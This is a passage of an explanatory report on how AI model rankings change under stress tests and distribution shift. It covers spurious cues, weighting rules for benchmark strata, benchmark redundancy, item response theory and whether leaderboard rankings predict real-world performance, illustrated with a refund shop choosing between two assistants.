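In the first foreign market, the cue is still better than the assistants' reading of the policy, so A stays first. In the other two the order reverses. The condition is

*q* at home > *c* > *q* abroad

This happens once the cue becomes less accurate than the assistants' use of the policy, even if the cue doesn't point the wrong way. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* describes a similar condition for a useful test, that the misleading correlation must reverse or become weak enough in the shifted data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports an extreme case, in which models trained in the standard way on data with a very strong cue did worse than guessing when the test reversed that cue.

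Suppose instead that the assistants all use the cue for 30% of messages and apply the policy to the rest with 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy. In the original setting, they get 76%, 83% and 90% of all messages right. Where the cue is right only 30% of the time, they get 58%, 65% and 72%. Every score falls by 18 points, so the order stays the same even though the cue is now usually wrong.

### Are well-behaved shifted tests the wrong tests?

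Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, think that many shifted test sets used to find out whether a model relies on spurious cues are misspecified for this purpose, because they don't include a shift that makes the cues harmful. A model that uses every available cue often does best on these sets. They prove that under the conditions for a good test, accuracy on reference and shifted data should not have a strong positive correlation, but most of the leading datasets they examined show one.

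The datasets can still be useful, because the argument concerns only tests of reliance on cues. If the shop expects its foreign customers to resemble those in a misspecified test set, it still needs to know the accuracy on that set. The second set of assistants also shows that a rising line can appear after a cue has reversed, if the models rely on the cue equally. Before concluding from a line that the test was too easy, a tester should therefore check whether the cue became unreliable, for example by measuring how often the cue alone gives the right answer in each dataset.

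Even when models with higher reference accuracy also do better on a shifted test overall, they can do worse on part of it. Suppose 60% of a shifted test consists of ordinary messages and 40% of messages with a misleading cue. Assistant A gets 90% of the first group right and 40% of the second, and assistant B gets 80% and 50%. A leads overall, by 70% to 68%, although B is ten points better on the misleading messages. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used datasets for such reversals and found coherent subsets, sometimes more than half of the shifted data, in which models with higher reference accuracy did worse. The strongest evidence for these reversals would come from models that were not used to find the subsets.

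Most of this work uses images, and there is less evidence on language models. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers also found spurious correlations in Civil Comments, a collection of about two million comments from news sites. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) tested language models from the OLMo2 and OPT families on several shifted test sets at different points during fine-tuning. It then removed the part of each score that reference accuracy could explain and compared the remainders. Models that did better than expected on one shifted test sometimes did better than expected on another and sometimes did worse, depending on the model. Success on one shifted test therefore does not reliably show that a language model will do well on others.

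### Predicting a change of order

Two models swap places under exactly one condition:

A's loss − B's loss > A's original lead

For the assistants with a misleading cue, the left side is the difference in how often they use the cue, multiplied by the drop in the cue's accuracy. For assistants A and C in the table, with a cue whose accuracy falls from 90% to 30%, this is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 points, much more than A's five-point lead on the standard benchmark.

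Close scores on a standard benchmark are the most common sign that a stress test may rank models differently, because a small difference in how many points each model loses under stress can reverse their order. The newest models often have close scores because they score near the top of the benchmark. In Humanity's First Exam, for example, the best scores were tied at 100%, and GPT-6 Astra's lowest score was higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's at low effort but lower at the highest effort.

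Differences in how much models' scores drop are harder to foresee. They are likely when an edit affects the models' text processing or answer format in different ways, as quotation marks did in Brittlebench, or when one model refuses altered prompts that others answer. They are also likely when a test consists of one model's past mistakes. To predict them under a population shift, a tester can look for features that used to go with the right answer but no longer do.

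A small trial can then measure the losses. For example, assistant A might lead B by two points on ordinary messages. If altering 100 messages makes A lose nine answers it previously got right and B lose three different ones, and neither gains any, A would be expected to fall four points behind. However, the standard error is about 3.4 points, even if the original two-point lead is known exactly. With 400 messages and the same pattern, the standard error would be 1.7 points and the evidence for a reversal would be fairly convincing. Grading both assistants on 400 altered messages would take 40 hours at three minutes per answer.

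## Which ranking should guide a decision when they disagree?

Suppose the refund shop has to choose between two assistants, and its testers have measured both on three kinds of message:

| Type of message | Share of messages | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, spelled correctly | 80% | 95% | 85% |
| One question, misspelled | 15% | 80% | 82% |
| Two questions | 5% | 40% | 70% |

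There are three common ways to turn these figures into a ranking:

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight each stratum by its share of messages | 90.0 | 83.8 |
| Weight the strata equally | 71.7 | 79.0 |
| Take the worst stratum | 40 | 70 |

A wins under the first rule and B under the other two. The shop has to choose a rule based on what it wants from an assistant. More testing would not settle the choice, because all three rules use the same results.

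### What each rule is good for

Usage weights suit a shop that wants as few wrong answers as possible and loses about the same amount from each one. If a wrong answer to a two-question message costs *c* times as much as any other, the mistakes in 100 messages cost 7 + 3*c* with A and 14.7 + 1.5*c* with B, so B is better once *c* exceeds about 5.1. B would also overtake A on usage weights if two-question messages rose to about 21% of all messages and the other two kinds kept their proportions relative to each other. Usage weights need regular updating, since the real user messages in WildChat changed measurably within about a year.

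Equal weights make sense when nobody knows the mix of messages, for example before the shop opens in a new country. But the result depends on how the testers divided the messages. If the testers split the correctly spelled messages into four topics, each with the same accuracy as before, A leads by 83.3 to 82.0.

The worst-stratum rule suits a shop that has promised every group of customers a minimum standard. But it depends only on each assistant's lowest score, so an assistant with 71% accuracy in every stratum would rank above B. A compromise is to set a minimum, say 60% in each stratum, and choose the assistant with the best usage-weighted score among those that meet it, which here is B. If a program can recognise the three kinds of message, the shop could also send correctly spelled single questions to A and the rest to B, and together they would get 91.8% right.

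*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts three conditions from educational testing for using a score in a decision. The decision rule should reflect the value of each outcome, treat subgroups fairly and have no harmful side effects. Usage weights could meet the first condition but fail the second, for instance if most two-question messages came from non-native writers.

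### Weights that nobody chose

A benchmark that averages over its items also has weights, even if nobody chose them. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, studied the effect of these weights on four benchmarks, using 8 to 14 models of the GPT-4 generation for each. They recorded how each model did on every item, then grouped items with similar patterns of results. The groups were more distinct than chance would produce, so many items partly repeated the same test. When they reweighted items using these groups, some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking.

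On ANLI, the adversarial inference benchmark, the reasons people had given for failures, such as a model's inability to do arithmetic, predicted models' failures on the same items better than similar wording, which did not explain them. A tester could therefore balance a test by topic and still give one weakness too much weight.

Ailem and colleagues also tried 100,000 random sets of weights. Accuracy changed by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks, and ANLI's top two models swapped places in about half of the sets. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because random weights drawn this way reproduce ordinary sampling error, which is why statisticians use them in the Bayesian bootstrap. With 1,200 items and 70% accuracy, the standard error is 1.3 points, and the most extreme of 100,000 draws should be five or six points from the average. Two models that swap places in half of the draws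 are practically tied.

The same problem arises when a leaderboard averages over benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 90 on mathematics and 60 on writing, and model B scores 80 and 75. B leads by 77.5 to 75. If the leaderboard lists the mathematics benchmark five times, A leads by 85 to 79.2. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, correct for such repetition by giving benchmark *i* a weight proportional to

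1 ÷ Σⱼ *k*(*d*ᵢⱼ)

where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the descriptions of benchmarks *i* and *j*. The function *k* is 1 for identical descriptions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Each of the five copies therefore gets a fifth of the weight, and B leads again.

Lin and Lin tested this on developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. Adding four copies of an existing benchmark moved models by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 with corrected weights. But the corrected ranking was no better at predicting how models would rank on held-out benchmarks. In the stricter of two tests, the average Spearman correlation was 0.839 with the correction and 0.840 without it. Using all the available benchmarks instead of a selected ten raised the correlation from 0.804 to 0.839. The correction protects well against a list that overrepresents some kinds of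 benchmark, but it doesn't account for what a buyer needs.

A buyer who already trusts a ranking of some models can choose weights that reproduce it. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) learns such weights from 4,364 models' results on about 21,000 questions, to put as many pairs of models as possible in the preferred order. That order came from a reward model, a program that scores answers, so matching it does not show that the weights suit real users.

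### Saying what a higher score means

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every evaluation depends on a theory of what it means to be capable at a task, and that testers should state theirs. The usual theory, classical test theory, treats each score as a true score plus random error, so testers simply take the average. Item response theory instead assumes that a model has an underlying ability θ and gets question *i* right with probability

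σ(*a*ᵢθ − *b*ᵢ)

Here *b*ᵢ is the question's difficulty, *a*ᵢ measures how well the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

This is another weighting rule. If two models answer the same questions, the one with the larger sum of *a*ᵢ over the questions it got right has the higher estimated ability. Suppose three questions have *a* values of 2, 1 and 0.5. A model that gets only the first one right has a sum of 2, and a model that gets only the other two right has a sum of 1.5. The first model has the higher estimated ability despite fewer right answers. This ranking may be useful to a researcher who wants to know which model is stronger in general. But the weights don't depend on how often customers ask each question, so the shop should prefer the share of messages answered correctly.

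Jo and Wilson applied four theories to seven open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using eight tasks such as spotting sarcasm and finding rhymes. Two of the theories, the average and the ability estimate, mostly ranked the models alike. The other two estimate how well a model has mastered each of several skills, and from the same answers they produced very different scores for social reasoning. One of them included world knowledge as a separate skill and attributed some of the mistakes on film recommendations to a lack of it, so its scores for social reasoning were much higher.

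Jo and Wilson also tested an unstated assumption behind most benchmarks, that the effects of wording cancel out. They may not, because a benchmark usually has only one wording per question, often by the same few writers. Jo and Wilson gave the models 20 wordings of each question. Scores on the original wording differed from the average over the new ones by up to 15 points, in either direction. On a task about judging causes, one small Qwen model and one small Gemma model beat larger models from their own families on the original wording but lost to them on the new ones.

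Jo and Wilson consider the new order more plausible because larger models are usually better. However, that task has only 146 questions, so the standard error of a score is about four points. Rewording the questions reduces the influence of wording, but it doesn't test whether the order would hold on different questions. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the differences on the film task were smaller, at most about eight points.

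Jo and Wilson think that stating the theory behind a benchmark makes clear what a score predicts. One objection is that a benchmark only needs to predict how models do in use, whatever its theory, and they accept that performance in use may be the final test. They propose that testers publish a short card stating what a higher score means, how the task divides into skills, which sources of variation they averaged over, and whether another theory would change the result.

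### Why order can survive when scores fall

A standard ranking may still be useful for new data because models may keep their order even if all their scores drop. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain this using validity theory, the study of which conclusions a test score supports. A score alone supports few conclusions, and each further conclusion has its own conditions. The conclusion that a model will score 90% on similar data requires a large enough random sample of test items that played no part in building the model. The conclusion that it will also score 90% on other benchmarks requires its performance to be stable across them. A claim about the models' order requires less, because their scores can change as long as the order stays the same.

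Their main evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new test set built by following the original procedure. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their order stayed the same. On an easier version of the new test, none of the 13 leading models moved by more than one place. The top two swapped, but they had tied at 96.2% on the original test.

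In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different. They trained the main model designs that had led to progress on ImageNet from scratch on the new data, and the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet's rankings were good enough to track engineering progress, although its scores were not a reliable guide to accuracy elsewhere.

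A ranking that gets large differences right can still be a poor guide to the top two models, as with "Accuracy on the Line". When experts allowed several correct labels per photograph, the gaps between image models shrank. In a 2017 competition to predict teenagers' life outcomes, resampling the test data changed the winner for school grades more than half of the time.

### What differs for language models

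Salaudeen and Hardt ranked model designs that were all trained on the same data. Someone choosing a language model, however, compares finished products whose developers used different and often secret training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models may seem better than another only because its developers trained it on more material relevant to the test. This can happen without contamination, for example if a developer's training data includes many multiple-choice exercises but none of the benchmark's own questions.

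Standard benchmarks for language models disagree with one another much more than the ImageNet results might suggest. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks. Zhang (2026) gives the average Kendall correlation between two benchmarks' rankings as 0.52, which means that about 76% of pairs of models came out in the same order. Fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's own training data before testing raised the average correlation to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how well each developer had prepared a model for a given test.

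*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gets a similar result without using a benchmark's training data. After the adjustment, model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, were much more similar. Rankings on GSM8K and an altered version of it were already similar and stayed so. This fits *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which found that paraphrasing questions lowers scores a lot but leaves the ranking fairly stable. Brittlebench found larger changes in ranking, but mainly from edits to format.

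The adjusted ranking is more useful if the shop plans to tune a model on its own messages, because it then needs to know how good each model becomes after tuning. If the shop will use a model as released, it also benefits from the developer's preparation, and Zhang and colleagues agree that ordinary testing remains useful for judging models that are ready to deploy. But preparation for multiple-choice questions helps little if the shop's customers write in free text.

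### Do rankings predict performance elsewhere?

The most direct way to choose between two rankings is to check which one better predicts how models perform on the task that matters. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging leaderboards for AI agents this way. It cites a 149-team competition in which agents handled industrial maintenance tasks. The Spearman correlation between the public and hidden test rankings was 0.69 on the planning track and −0.13 on the execution track.

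The execution comparison has only 13 teams, so the 95% interval for its correlation is wide, from about −0.64 to 0.45. The data are compatible with a moderate positive correlation but not a strong one. The planning result is more certain, but its 20 teams had only eight different public scores, so many of them tied on the public test.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran a larger check in August for *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They ranked 23 open models from six families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on four well-known common-sense benchmarks. They then compared those rankings with the same models' rankings on eight other tasks that should require common sense, such as recognising sarcasm, working out what someone falsely believes and judging whether a sequence of physical events is possible.

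Depending on the benchmark and the scoring measure, models moved by an average of about six to seven places. If the two rankings had been completely unrelated, the expected movement would have been

(23² − 1) ÷ (3 × 23) = 7.7 places

The benchmarks were therefore only slightly better than chance at predicting a model's rank on a typical task. They were also poor at identifying the best models, since the top three on a benchmark usually included at most one of the top three on another task. Results varied widely by task. WinoGrande, the pronoun test, had a correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task, while some benchmarks correlated negatively with a task about what speakers imply.

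Small tests explain part of this. One task had only 31 items, so the standard error of a score near 50% is nine points. If the models' true accuracies also had a standard deviation of nine points, half of the variance in their scores would be noise. Even a perfect predictor of true accuracy would then have a correlation of only about √0.5, or 0.71, with the scores. But noise cannot easily explain the negative correlations, since the task about implied meaning had about 121 items. The models were also a mixed group that included some from 2022. The eight tasks are themselves research datasets, which Gevers and Daelemans scored by the probability that a model gave to each possible answer, so performance on them is not the same as usefulness to customers.

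The study is also the closest available check on stress tests. Gevers and Daelemans included a revised version of each benchmark. Two versions, WinoWhat and Physical IQA-RUP, reword the original items, and the other two filter out faulty ones. The table gives the average correlation with accuracy on the eight tasks.

| Benchmark | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Physical IQA (reworded) | 0.379 | 0.373 |
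| WinoGrande (reworded) | 0.343 | 0.250 |
| HellaSwag (filtered) | 0.340 | 0.335 |
| Social IQA (filtered) | 0.279 | 0.282 |

None of the revised versions was clearly better. Three of them ranked the models almost as the originals did, so their predictions could hardly differ. WinoWhat changed the ranking, but it correlated less with the false-belief task than the original did (0.35 versus 0.88). A stress test that reorders models is therefore not necessarily closer to real use. However, this evidence covers only two reworded benchmarks, and neither draws its inputs from a new population of users. Patel and colleagues propose a stronger check with paraphrases, renamed equipment, shifted dates and irrelevant details, but they have not run it.

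### What a benchmark's name tells a buyer

Choosing a benchmark by the skill in its name does not reliably avoid irrelevant rankings. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (September 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended on answer format, leaving 48. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" were distinct skills, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. In general they did not, and this held for models released both before and after October 2024.

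One likely reason is that some models are better at almost everything. Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability, so their result does not show that the skills are identical. But it suggests that a buyer learns little extra about a model's reasoning by choosing a benchmark labeled "reasoning".

Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between rankings about twice as strongly as a shared skill did (coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14). When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a judging model and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.53 and a shared skill no longer predicted agreement. Format could matter because writing a full answer requires different abilities from picking an option, or because judging models give higher grades to some of the same kinds of answers, and the correlations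 cannot separate these explanations.

The study compares benchmarks only with one another, so it cannot show which ranking is right for a given use. The shop's assistant writes replies in its own words, so the study is still a reason for the shop to give less weight to multiple-choice rankings. The shop should also have people check some of the grades, in case the judging model gives one assistant higher grades only for its style.

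### Matching the test to the decision

With only two assistants to choose from, the shop can grade both on its own messages instead of finding out which public ranking predicts best. It should choose its weighting rule first, because the best sample depends on the rule. Suppose it has time to grade 300 answers from each assistant, which takes 30 hours at three minutes per answer. The table gives the approximate standard error of each gap between A and B, assuming their mistakes are unrelated.

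| Sample | Usage-weighted gap (6.2 points) | Gap on two-question messages (30 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 random messages | 2.7 | 17 |
| 100 messages of each kind | 3.5 | 7 |

A random sample is better if the shop wants the fewest mistakes overall, but it would contain only about 15 two-question messages, too few to tell whether A is worse on them. If the shop cares most about the kind of message with the lowest score, it should take 100 messages of each kind. It can still calculate the overall scores from that sample by weighting each kind by its share of actual usage.
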